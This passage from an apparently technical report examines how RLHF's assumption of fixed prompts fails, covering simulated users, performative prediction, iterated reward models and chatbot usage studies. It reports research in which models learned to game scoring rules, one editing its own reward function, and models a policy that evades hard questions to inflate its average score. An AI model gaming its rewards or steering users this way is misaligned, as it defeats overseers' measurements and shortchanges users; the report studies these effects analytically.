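| Maths, accuracy | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the prompted model. The absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 points. On the document task, training with rewards that look ahead also worked better than the same training with immediate rewards. This comparison is closer to a direct test of the bandit approach.

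They then tested the model on people, and the results are the strongest evidence here that training with a simulated user can carry over to real ones. Each of 201 online workers wrote a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. The original's ratings fell between turns 6 and 9, while the trained model's rose as the conversation continued. The human study didn't include a model given the same extra training with immediate rewards, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from looking ahead.

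The model also learned to ask for clarification too often. On a separate test, it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90% before training, though it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%. It may have learned to expect vagueness because it practised with a user instructed to be vague.

### The simulated user as an assumption

When a language model plays the user in these experiments, its messages depend on the policy, but its rule for producing them, T, doesn't change. *MIMESIS*, an October 2026 method, fixes T explicitly by training a simulated user and then freezing it before training an agent through repeated conversations with it. The simulated user's messages go into the agent's prompts, but the training loss covers only the agent's replies. The simulator also produces private thoughts and reactions, which the researchers turn into coaching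 notes for the agent. These notes are available only during training, and the agent sees only the public transcript when it is holding a conversation.

Multi-turn training therefore replaces single-reply RLHF's assumption that prompts are exogenous with the assumption that the way people respond to a given transcript is fixed. The new assumption is more plausible, but it makes the quality of the simulated user very important.

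*UserProxyBench* (2026) tested the same agent with seven simulated users, who sometimes gave away information that the agent should have had to ask for. When they did, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked 0.26 fewer questions in successful tasks, but earned the same reward. The pattern was consistent across all seven. An agent trained on those conversations could learn to skip questions that real users need it to ask.

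The choice of simulated user changed the average number of questions by 25%. The benchmark measures whether simulated users follow their instructions, not whether they resemble people, and its researchers didn't train agents to see whether the effect persists. The result still contrasts with CollabLLM, whose simulated user was instructed to say too little.

Realism and obedience can also conflict. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) starts with a simulator trained to imitate logged users, then uses reinforcement learning to keep it on task without losing its natural style. According to *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026), earlier research found that agents scored significantly worse when the simulated user was a model trained to write more realistic messages. If so, agents will probably do worse with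 people than with an ordinary prompted simulator.

Some researchers also let the simulated user set the reward. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares training on the simulator's own ratings with training on a separate judge's ratings. When the simulator both writes the next message and scores the reply, an error in its model of what people want can affect both.

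### Agents and loops without a user

The same problem arises when a language model uses tools, even if nobody replies to it. When it searches a database, the result becomes part of its next prompt, and a different search would have returned something else. Shi and colleagues treat such tasks as MDPs, and Shani and colleagues include tool use in their framework by counting each call as an action. Researchers who train agents over many tool calls have therefore already moved beyond the bandit model. The bandit model fits best when developers tune one reply at a time on human preferences, with everything before the reply fixed.

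Tools can be easier to model than people. A calculator always returns the same answer to the same input, so it adds no randomness that would break DPO's cancellation across whole sequences of calls. Live web searches and shared files are less predictable.

A model's output can also become part of its later input. An agent may attempt a task, see its score, write down what went wrong and try again with all of this in its context. Its later prompts then depend on its earlier choices, even though its parameters don't change. McKee-Reid and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, call this in-context reinforcement learning. They found that it can lead models to game a task's scoring rule in ways they might not on a first attempt or after ordinary training.

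The researchers also used these loops to generate training data for expert iteration, in which a model makes many attempts and then trains on the successful ones. When the attempts included in-context reflection, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini became more likely to learn to game the scoring, and in the most extreme cases it edited its own reward function.

An agent that keeps trying has more chances to find an exploit, even if it doesn't learn from its mistakes. If a model finds one in 1% of independent attempts, the chance that it does so at least once in 50 attempts is about 39%. The model can raise this chance further by reflecting on which attempts came close. A safety test that gives the model each prompt once would usually miss the exploit, even if the test prompts were a perfect sample of what users first ask.

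## When a deployed model changes the prompts it later receives

A reply can affect the user's next message, what she asks next week, and whether she comes back. Training on simulated conversations doesn't capture the last two effects, because each conversation still begins with an opening message from a stored list.

Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of prompts that the model would receive, called D_π earlier. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced this notation for models whose predictions change the data they later receive. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

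A chatbot can change its later prompts through several channels:

- Who stays. People who get poor answers may leave, and their questions leave with them.
- Which tasks people bring. A user who gets bad legal advice may keep using the model, but only for recipes.
- How people phrase their requests. Users learn which wordings work and drop the ones that don't.
- Which prompts enter the next training set. Developers may keep only prompts on which the current model does badly, or only those that a reward model can score.

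Filtering prompts for training changes the distribution that the next model learns from without changing what users send. Only usage records can show how large the other effects are.

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model would receive the same distribution whenever the company deployed it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), describes this as an environment that has no memory and always reacts as if the current model were the first. The assumption is doubtful for chatbots, since someone who gave up on last year's model may never find out that this year's is better.

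People also react to what they believe about a model. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) separates the model that users respond to from the one that makes the decisions. For instance, an airline can advertise one price and charge another. Similarly, a chatbot advertised as a good tutor will attract homework questions before it has answered any.

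### The term that training leaves out

With D(x; θ) for the probability of prompt x under D(θ), the objective becomes

J(θ) = Σₓ D(x; θ) · Jₓ(θ)

where Jₓ(θ) is the objective for a single prompt, as before. Both factors now depend on θ, so the gradient gains the extra term mentioned earlier:

∇J(θ) = Σₓ D(x; θ) · ∇Jₓ(θ) + Σₓ Jₓ(θ) · ∇D(x; θ)

The first term improves the replies to the prompts that arrive, and the second changes which prompts arrive. Standard RLHF differentiates only through the replies, so it keeps just the first term, even if the company refreshes its list every week with its users' latest prompts. A fresh list shows which prompts came in under the current model, but not how the prompts would change if the model changed slightly.

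We can also write the second term as an average over the prompts that arrive:

E_{x∼D(θ)} [ Jₓ(θ) · ∇log D(x; θ) ]

This term has the same form as the policy gradient, with ∇log D(x; θ) in place of ∇log π(y|x). Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues describe methods that follow the full gradient, but they need a mathematical model of D(θ), and nobody has one for a chatbot's users.

A company could instead run an experiment to estimate the effect of one change to the model. If the change raises the share of easy questions from 50% to 52%, the company would need about 10,000 independent prompts from each of two groups of users to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment would measure only one direction of change, while a language model has billions of parameters. But companies also choose between finished models by their results with users, and this selection could reintroduce the effect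 of the second term.

### A model that discourages hard questions

Suppose θ is a single number between 0 and 1 that measures how far a model discourages hard questions, perhaps by giving them curt or evasive replies. Easy prompts make up a share 0.5 + 0.2θ of the total. Replies to easy prompts always score 1, and replies to hard prompts score 0.5 − θ². If we leave out the KL penalty, the average score is

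J(θ) = (0.5 + 0.2θ) · 1 + (0.5 − 0.2θ)(0.5 − θ²)

In the first case, a company trains on a stored list of prompts. Its best choice is θ = 0, because discouraging hard questions only lowers the score on those questions, whatever the mix of prompts on the list. When the company deploys that model, half of the prompts that arrive are hard, and the average score is 0.750. Retraining on the new prompts gives θ = 0 again.

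Now count the change in the mix. The two terms of the gradient are

−2θ(0.5 − 0.2θ) and 0.2(0.5 + θ²)

At θ = 0 the first term is zero and the second is 0.1, so discouraging hard questions a little raises the average. The terms balance at θ ≈ 0.107.

| | θ = 0 | θ ≈ 0.107 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of easy prompts | 50.0% | 52.1% |
| Score on easy prompts | 1 | 1 |
| Score on hard prompts | 0.500 | 0.489 |
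| Average score | 0.750 | 0.755 |

The average rises although no prompt gets a better reply. If the number of easy questions stays at 500, the new mix means that the number of hard ones has fallen from 500 to about 459. The total score then falls from 750 to about 724, while the average rises because the model's bad answers have led users to ask fewer hard questions.

The model with θ = 0 is performatively stable, meaning that it is the best model for the prompts its own deployment produces, with those prompts held fixed. The model with θ ≈ 0.107 is performatively optimal, meaning that it has the highest score once we count its effect on the prompts, but it isn't stable. A company that deployed it would receive 52.1% easy prompts and calculate that θ = 0 would score 0.761 on that mix. It would then retrain to θ = 0, the hard prompts would return, and the average score would settle at 0.750.

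Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that neither property implies the other, and that stability is much easier to check. To check stability, developers only have to retrain on the prompts the model receives and see whether they get the same model back. To show that a model is optimal, developers would have to compare it with every other model, each on the prompts it would receive.

The optimum in this example also depends on information that preference data don't contain. A reward model with an offset of 0.5 on every hard prompt would fit the same comparisons equally well. With that offset, a hard prompt is worth 1 − θ², and the best choice is θ = 0 even after counting the change in the prompt mix. The offset doesn't change the stable model. So developers who wanted to include the second term would first have to decide how much a mediocre answer to a hard question is worth compared with a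 good answer to an easy one.

A performatively optimal model can also be inaccurate by design. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues adapt an example from Perdomo and colleagues in which a bank predicts whether applicants will repay their loans, and a higher prediction makes repayment more likely. Suppose that 70% of one type of applicant would repay if the bank predicted 50%, and that each ten-point increase in the prediction raises the repayment rate by two percentage points. The stable model predicts 75%, which matches the share who repay. The optimal model predicts 83%, but only 77% repay. Its average squared error is still smaller than the stable model's because it makes the outcomes less uncertain, which reduces the error by more than its bias adds.

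### When retraining settles down

Most companies retrain periodically on new data, so they optimize each model for the prompts that the previous one attracted. Whether this process converges depends partly on how flexibly the policy can respond to different prompts.

If the policy can choose its replies to each prompt separately, the mix of prompts doesn't affect the best policy, π*, so retraining returns the same policy each time. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) makes the same point for models that predict an outcome or the next token. The result holds only if every prompt keeps a positive probability, so it would fail if everyone with hard questions stopped using the model.

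A policy that shares parameters between prompts has to compromise, and the best compromise depends on the mix. For this more general case, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if

ε < γ/L

Here ε measures how sensitive the data are to the model. If the parameters move some distance, the data distribution moves at most ε times that distance. (The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance the data must move to turn one into the other.) The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which must be strongly convex, or bowl-shaped. L limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues call this constant β, but this report uses β for the KL weight.

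When the condition holds, there is only one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εL/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold. Under a further smoothness condition, every performative optimum lies close to the stable model.

Without such limits, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half, and 0 otherwise. A model that predicts 0 makes the outcome 1, so retraining changes the prediction to 1. That makes the outcome 0, and the cycle repeats forever. A navigation app can behave similarly if it congests a clear road by sending everyone down it.

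The earlier example of beginners and experts asking about tax shows what the condition means for RLHF. The policy had a single probability p of giving everyone a detailed reply, and training on a share w of beginners gave log(p/(1 − p)) = (2w − 1)/β. Now suppose that beginners are more likely to stay if they get detailed replies, and experts if they get short ones, so that w = 0.5 + 0.8(p − 0.5). If the company always measures the KL penalty from the original model, one round of retraining turns p into a new value p′:

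log(p′/(1 − p′)) = 1.6(p − 0.5)/β

Each round multiplies the distance from p = 0.5 by at most 0.4/β. With β = 1, a model that starts at 0.51 moves to 0.504 and keeps approaching 0.5. With β = 0.1, it goes from 0.51 to 0.54, 0.65, 0.92 and then 0.999. By then about 90% of the users are beginners, and experts almost never get the short replies they want. The average reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, largely because most of the experts have left.

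The even split is still performatively stable when β is 0.1, since training on equal numbers of beginners and experts gives p = 0.5. But there are two other stable models, one for each group, and retraining moves towards one of them after the slightest imbalance. The KL penalty prevents this when β is above 0.4, by supplying the curvature that Perdomo and colleagues' condition requires. Hardt finds that regularisation, a penalty on large predictions, has a similar effect when a model influences the outcomes it predicts. With a large enough penalty, retraining converges even if that influence is strong.

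Real language models may not meet the condition. Their loss isn't strongly convex in the parameters, since many different settings can produce the same replies. A small change in the parameters may also change the prompts a lot, for example if the model starts refusing a popular request. Nobody has measured ε for a chatbot.

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) addresses part of this problem by making D depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits a chatbot because users see only the replies, so two models that always replied in the same way would attract the same prompts. But this change doesn't limit how strongly users react. Perdomo and colleagues' condition is sufficient for convergence, so a model that fails it may still converge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

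### When poorly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model one of these channels in detail, which is who stays. Users belong to groups, and each group has its own fixed distribution of requests. In each round,

users in group k next round = (users in group k now) · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

where Rₖ is the group's average loss, ν is the fraction of users who stay at that level of loss, and bₖ is the number of new arrivals. The company then trains a new model on everyone's data. The requests it receives depend on how many users each group had before, so this model has the memory that D(θ) lacks.

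In the simplest example, one group wants the answer −1 and the other wants +1. The model gives everyone the same number θ, and a user's loss is the squared distance between θ and the answer she wants. If the groups are the same size, the best θ is 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. If the fraction of users who stay is e^(−loss), about 37% of each group stays each round, and new arrivals replace the rest.

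This balance is fair but unstable. If one group becomes slightly larger, the model moves towards it, more of its members stay, and the imbalance grows. Each round multiplies a small imbalance by 3/e, or about 1.10. A 51–49 split becomes roughly 57–43 after 20 rounds, and eventually the model gives one group exactly what it wants. Both groups gain the same number of new users throughout.

Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a classifier that was initially about equally accurate for two groups and found the same pattern. Random variation gave one group a slight advantage, and after 500 rounds the other group supplied almost none of the data. In most runs, the shrinking group's accuracy dropped quickly after about 300 rounds.

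They also tested an autocomplete system with 1,000 online workers. Each worker typed ten tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English, using one of ten systems trained on different mixes of the two. Afterwards the workers rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the number of users would change over time. The study therefore links a model's quality to people's stated willingness to return, but it did not observe whether anyone left. The workers were also typing assigned tweets, so their reactions may differ from those of people who normally write in the dialect they were given.

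The remedy is to train for the worst case among all mixes of groups within a certain distance of the current one. In practice this gives more weight to examples with a high loss, so the company doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. In the simulated classification task, it kept accuracy at about 80% for the group that would otherwise have been disadvantaged. In the autocomplete study, it raised the median satisfaction of workers typing African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to continue from 0.70 to 0.85.

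This method would be harder to apply to RLHF because it has to identify which users are badly served, and a low reward model score might reflect only a prompt offset. Hashimoto and colleagues also warn that an attacker can create high-loss examples that look like a neglected minority.

### When the reward model changes too

A deployed policy can also affect the reward model it is later trained on. In iterated RLHF, developers collect new comparisons of the current policy's replies, retrain the reward model on them, and then train the policy again. This effect can occur even if the prompts don't change. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies it under the assumption that the distribution of prompts is fixed.

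Let φ*(θ) be the reward model's parameters after it has been retrained on replies from the policy θ. Changing θ affects the policy's score directly, through its replies, and indirectly, through φ*. Gauthier and colleagues show that the gradient again has two terms. The first is the usual policy gradient. The second, which they call parameter steering, measures how the policy's replies change the future reward model. Standard iterated RLHF drops the steering term, just as it drops the effect on prompts. A complete gradient would have three terms, which account for changes in the replies, the mix of prompts and the reward model.

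Gauthier and colleagues argue that dropping the steering term can cause "alignment collapse", in which the policy finds replies that the reward model overrates and produces more of them, and retraining on those replies reinforces the error. They propose lowering a reply's score if retraining on it would probably lower its reward. Calculating this exactly requires knowing what people truly prefer, so a practical version uses the change in scores between the last two reward models as a sign of which replies are overrated.

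In a small simulation with a known true reward, the standard method approached the best policy and then drifted away, while the corrected method reached it. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward.

The researchers then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 rounds, using another language model in place of the human judges. In each round, the policy wrote eight replies to a prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one. A third model compared how the final policies answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

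| Correction | Wins against standard method | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the judge's true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Uses the last two reward models | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The larger improvement isn't a fair measure of the correction, because that version could use the judge to choose between replies and the standard method couldn't. Developers could use the other version in practice, but its advantage is small. It won 52.5% of the comparisons, counting each tie as half a win.

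It is also unclear whether a policy should take full account of its influence on the reward model. The full objective is the score that the retrained reward model will give, and a policy could raise that score by making the reward model more generous. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that this objective gives a bonus to replies that push the reward model to overrate them. Their practical correction is narrower and mainly penalises overrated replies. In the example with hard questions, restoring the missing term made the answers worse, so the effect of such a term depends on what the score rewards.

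Other experiments suggest that iterated RLHF often works reasonably well without correction. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds on the same set of prompts, using a large reward model in place of people. The gap between the trained reward model and the large one generally shrank from round to round, though the improvement slowed after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained.

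Retraining worked best when it kept the comparisons from every round and restarted the policy each time from the original fine-tuned model. When each round instead continued from the last policy, a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model often failed to recover. Gauthier and colleagues' small simulation trained the reward model on only the 50 most recent examples and never restarted the policy, which may help explain the collapse.

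Keeping old data is less helpful when a model learns by imitating text, some of which earlier models wrote. Hardt calculates what happens if people write 10% of the new text in each round and the latest model writes the rest. If developers discard the old text each time, the model's error falls to a tenth of its initial size after 22 rounds. If they keep everything, the same reduction takes roughly ten billion rounds, because the errors of every earlier model stay in the training data. Wolf and colleagues' old comparisons avoid this problem because each one records a judgement of a reply, and that judgement remains valid however bad the reply was.

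## What usage records show about changing prompts

Prompts can change even if the model has no effect on them, as when homework questions surge in September. The model's effect on prompts is hard to find in usage records because they contain only what people asked the model they had, not what they would have asked a different one.

Suppose questions about vaccines double in the month after a company releases a new model. There are several possible reasons:

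- Learning: users found that the new model answers medical questions well, so they bring it more of them.
- Persuasion: talking to the model changed what users believe or care about.
- Membership: a large group of nurses signed up.
- Features: the company added a way to upload medical records.
- Time: flu season began.

Some prompts change because users learn from the model's replies or are persuaded by them, but flu season changes prompts regardless of those replies. New members are harder to classify, because some join after hearing that the model gives good answers. The new feature might have attracted the same questions even if the company had kept the old model.

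### Version switches in WildChat

Most chat logs are private, so researchers often use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 IP addresses. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered the conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 through two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. One chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. They asked users to agree to the publication of their chats. Users didn't need an account, so IP addresses identify them only roughly, and some addresses changed in the middle of a conversation. The GPT-4 data has a gap from July to October 2023, when the researchers suspended that chatbot to save money.

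Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, used WildChat to look for a feedback loop between models and users. In their account, a model learns opinions from people and repeats them to its users, who become more confident in them. The next model learns from these users. In their mathematical version, each of n users gives the model's opinion a weight λ₂, and the model gives each user's opinion a weight λ₁. The group settles on a false belief if nλ₁λ₂ is greater than 1. With 100 users, it is enough for both weights to be just above 0.1.

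If this is happening, users' messages should become less varied as companies retrain their models on recent data. To measure variety, Qiu and colleagues used language models to extract concepts from the conversations and a clustering program to arrange them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They then considered pairs of concepts, u and v, drawn at random from a set of messages. If |T| is the number of concepts in the tree and |Tᵤᵥ| is the number in the smallest branch containing both u and v, then

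diversity = 1 − log E[ |T| / |Tᵤᵥ| ] / log |T|

The score is 1 if no two concepts share a branch smaller than the whole tree, and 0 if every message mentions the same concept. Because the formula averages before taking the logarithm, a few close pairs can have a large effect. In a tree of a million concepts, if 99% of pairs are unrelated and 1% are the same concept twice, the score is about 0.33. A single concept that makes up a tenth of all mentions would be enough to produce that 1%, so one big news story could lower the score considerably.

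Qiu and colleagues removed about 98,000 conversations that seemed to come from software sending the same template repeatedly. Their main measure uses only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

They then used a regression kink design, which tests whether the slope of a trend changes abruptly on a particular date. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of a version switch suggests the switch caused it. WildChat has three usable switches, two between versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and one between versions of GPT-4. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward at all three. Five alternative measures broadly supported the result for the GPT-4 switch and the earlier GPT-3.5 switch. For the later GPT-3.5 switch, only two of the six measures showed a statistically significant fall.

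On the main measure, diversity fell over the whole period among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When Qiu and colleagues included all concepts, diversity fell in both groups.

Changes in who was using the chatbots could explain some of this, so the researchers also looked at how individual users changed over time. They studied the most active 1% and adjusted for the date, language, conversation length and other factors. The estimated effect of a version switch on diversity was negative on all six measures, but only two estimates were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.030 and 0.035. The main measure had a p-value of 0.07. The agreement across the six measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because they overlap heavily. With six tests, two p-values slightly below 0.05 are also fairly weak evidence.

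The kink design controls for gradual changes in the user population or season, but not for a news event or new feature that arrives in the same week as the switch. Comparing each user with themselves over time controls for changes in the user population, to the extent that an IP address identifies a person. Neither method distinguishes learning from persuasion, and Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why diversity drops at the switches.

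Retraining on users' opinions is only one possible explanation. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of toxic chatbot replies fell sharply after June 2023, which they attribute mainly to an OpenAI update that month. If the updated model stopped complying with certain requests, the people who made them may have given up or left, which could have made users' messages less varied without changing anyone's opinions. About 41% of WildChat conversations also have more than one turn, so a new version could affect users' follow-up messages without changing what they came to ask. In either case, the model would have changed the prompts it received, so the result could count against exogeneity even if the lock-in explanation is wrong.

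### New users with different habits

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had more reliable records, from Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot, which identifies users by their accounts and cookies. They followed 11,905 people between April and September 2024, excluding anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months so that most would be new. The sample has about 250 people for each number of active days, from one to 50 or more. To see how overall usage was changing, they also drew about 1,000 random conversations from each day.

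They ran the same analysis on a later, larger edition of WildChat, using conversations from before September 2024. The table shows the share of conversations with each purpose at the start and end of each study period.

| Purpose | Copilot, start | Copilot, end | WildChat, start | WildChat, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 62.4% | 49.2% | 32.2% | 16.6% |
| More complex research | 12.7% | 19.2% | 22.7% | 11.3% |
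| Generating text | 6.1% | 11.6% | 22.8% | 55.3% |

Individual Copilot users changed much less than these totals suggest. Over a typical user's time with Copilot, messages became 6–10% more complex, as measured by sentence length, and the share of completed tasks rose by 2% at most. Users also brought 10–30% fewer kinds of task in the last quarter of their active days than in the first. The corresponding changes in the whole population were about three times as large, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large.

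To find out why, Hicke and Tomlinson looked at people who were active for only one to four days and so had little time to change. Those who started later already behaved like the later population, so Copilot's prompts had changed mainly because different people had started using it.

This is some evidence against a large effect through learning. If people rarely change what they use a chatbot for, its replies can't be changing their habits much. But the study used broad categories, with nine purposes and thirty subjects, so a user could ask very different medical questions because of an earlier answer and stay in the same category. Some users may also have changed in opposite directions and cancelled each other out in the averages, as Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge. The comparison over time leaves out anyone active on fewer than four days, which probably includes many people who gave up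 after a bad answer.

Stable habits also don't rule out a strong feedback loop. In the earlier tax-question retraining example, beginners and experts never changed what they wanted, and the mix shifted because badly served users left. We can't tell from the Copilot study whether newcomers came because of the quality of Copilot's answers, advertising, or the growing popularity of chatbots, since the study has no second model for comparison.

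The table also shows how unusual WildChat is. Complex research became more common on Copilot but less common on WildChat. Among the least active users, programming made up 14.5% of conversations on WildChat and 5.1% on Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. Overall, WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. This weakens the case for lock-in, because Qiu and colleagues assume that WildChat resembles wider use of GPT models, where OpenAI would have got its training data. The LENS experiments on the harm from a mismatch in prompts also relied on WildChat.

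It is similarly hard to infer cause and effect from developers' own reports. According to Hicke and Tomlinson, OpenAI's 2025 report on ChatGPT use gives trends for the whole user population, and Anthropic's March 2026 report on "learning curves" compares users by how long ago they signed up. People with older accounts may have learned from experience, but they are also early adopters who chose to stay.

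*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), another OpenAI report, follows about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode for three months. Following the same people removes the effect of new users joining, but not the effects of new features or the time of year.

### The first few chats

Habits may be hard to change because people form them so early. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied the opening messages of about 140,000 WildChat conversations by 7,955 users. They separated the task, such as a request for a poem, from its phrasing, such as "please" or "can you".

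Users kept bringing new tasks but soon stopped trying new ways of asking. Zhu and colleagues fitted curves to data from regular users and estimated that after 20 conversations, a user has made about 14 kinds of request but used only three or four kinds of phrasing. Most of the variety in phrasing appears within the first three to five conversations. Users settled on different styles, and there was no sign that these converged with experience.

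Early phrasing also predicted later phrasing well. Regular users who wrote "please" in any of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for the rest. Across 13 such words and phrases, later use was 5.7 to 49.4 times as likely among users who had used the word or phrase early. For a comma or the letter "b", which reveal little about how someone approaches a chatbot, the ratio was just over two.

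One explanation is path dependence, where small early choices have lasting effects. A user who happened to say "please" and got a good answer might keep saying it. But polite people would say "please" both early and late, whatever the model replied. Zhu and colleagues tried to adjust for this with a regression that gives each user a separate baseline. This doesn't solve the problem, because a user's early use doesn't change over time, so the regression still has to compare people who said "please" early with people who didn't. They accept that their data can't establish causes.

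The records also include 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4. Their last few messages to GPT-3.5 were phrased alike, but their first few messages to GPT-4 were noticeably different. This could mean that people start experimenting again when they try a new model. However, the users chose when to switch, perhaps because they had a new kind of task. More time also passed between the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 messages than between the GPT-3.5 messages themselves. A fairer test would also compare two successive groups of messages from people who stayed with GPT-3.5.

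If early replies do shape people's habits, a company that replaced its chatbot might see almost no change in users' prompts for months, because people would still be writing in the style they had developed with the old one. Replaying old prompts would then give a good estimate of how the new model would do at first, but not of how it would do with people who had never used the old one.

### Experiments that randomise the model

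Randomly assigning people to models removes most of these difficulties, because the groups initially differ only by chance and experience the same news and seasons. The clearest example is *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024), which studied image generators instead of chatbots. The researchers asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target image by writing at least ten prompts. Each participant used DALL-E 2, the more capable DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 with automatic prompt rewriting, without knowing which. The model had no memory of earlier attempts, so any connection between one prompt and the next came from the participant.

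People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, and the gap grew over the ten attempts. The researchers then ran prompts from the DALL-E 2 and ordinary DALL-E 3 groups through both models and measured how closely the results matched the target.

| Who wrote the prompts | Model that drew the image | Gain in similarity over DALL-E 2 users with DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 |
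| DALL-E 3 users | DALL-E 2 | 0.0020 (not significant) |
| DALL-E 3 users | DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 |

A developer who tested DALL-E 3 on prompts written for DALL-E 2 would have found only half of the improvement that users got. The other half came from users changing their prompts to suit the better model. The prompts therefore failed the replay test for exogeneity, even within a single session of about 22 minutes.

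Software can change prompts too. In the third group, GPT-4 rewrote participants' prompts before they reached DALL-E 3, and this rewriting removed 58% of the newer model's benefit. A record of the prompts DALL-E 3 received would have shown a large change that users neither made nor noticed.

These results may not carry over to chatbots. Participants had a fixed task and a cash incentive, so they couldn't bring a different task or leave for a competitor without giving up their payment. Even the direction of the effect could differ. Jahani and colleagues argue that a better model encourages people to put more effort into their prompts. Their simple formula gives the best amount of effort as log(a/k)/a, where a combines the model's ability with the user's skill and k measures how burdensome effort is. But this amount rises only until a reaches about 2.7 times k, after which it falls and a better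 model lets people write shorter prompts.

In one of the longer chatbot trials, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot had access to earlier sessions for some participants, to survey answers for others, and to no personal information for the rest. Many of the changes over the five days came from repeated use rather than personalisation, but personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice. The researchers chose each day's topic and the chatbot spoke first, so the trial doesn't show what people would have asked on their own.

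The OpenAI report also describes a 28-day trial with 981 ChatGPT users that varied both the chatbot's manner and the topic. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that one version of the voice was instructed to be spirited and captivating, and another to be formal and efficient. Some participants had assigned topics, while others could discuss anything. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) uses the same trial and reports that emotional support from the chatbot shifted people's preferences about whom to talk to, even when they hadn't chosen the topic. Someone who comes to prefer a chatbot for personal problems will probably bring it more of them, but the trial measured this preference with a survey, not from later prompts.

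No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to different chat models and then tracked what they chose to ask over the following weeks. Companies that test new models on some of their users may well already have this data.

### An experiment that would settle it

A company with a large chatbot could run the missing experiment like this:

1. Randomly assign new users to model A or model B for three months. Keep the name, price, interface and features the same, and don't tell users which model they have.
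2. Record each conversation's opening message separately from later ones, because follow-up messages depend on the model's replies in any case.
3. Count the prompts of each kind per person assigned, including people who leave. Looking only at shares could make a model that drives away hard questions seem to have an easier set of users.
4. After three months, switch a random half of each group to the other model. If people who now have the same model still ask different things depending on which one they had before, the earlier model had a lasting effect.
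5. Run both models on opening messages from both groups, as Jahani and colleagues did with images, to see how far the change in prompts would mislead a developer who tested a new model on old ones.

To separate learning from persuasion, the company could finish by giving everyone the same tasks and asking them to write prompts. Differences in those prompts would point to learning, since the tasks would be the same. A survey of people's opinions and interests, taken before and after, would help detect persuasion.

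The experiment would need to be large but feasible. The earlier estimate of about 10,000 prompts per group to detect a two-point rise in easy questions assumed that prompts are independent, but prompts from the same person are correlated. If each user sends 20 prompts and the correlation between them is 0.2, each group needs 4.8 times as many prompts, or about 48,000 from 2,400 users. If habits are as stable as the Copilot study suggests, the correlation could be higher and the experiment would need more people.

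Assigning individuals to models after they sign up can't show how a model's reputation affects who signs up. To measure that, the company would have to assign models to whole cities or universities, so that people who talk to each other mostly have the same model. This would take longer and need many more users, but the Copilot results suggest that most of the change may come from new users.

Researchers outside the companies could run a smaller version. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies, which would let researchers randomise what volunteers see without the company's help. The researchers could then track the volunteers' later prompts, though people who agree to install the extension may not be typical users.

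## Whether training rewards a model for changing its prompts

A model can change what people ask even if nobody trained it to. It would be more worrying if training rewarded the model for doing so, because the model could then get better and better at steering its users. Standard RLHF seems to rule this out:

1. During training, the next prompt comes from a stored list, whatever the policy replied to the last one.
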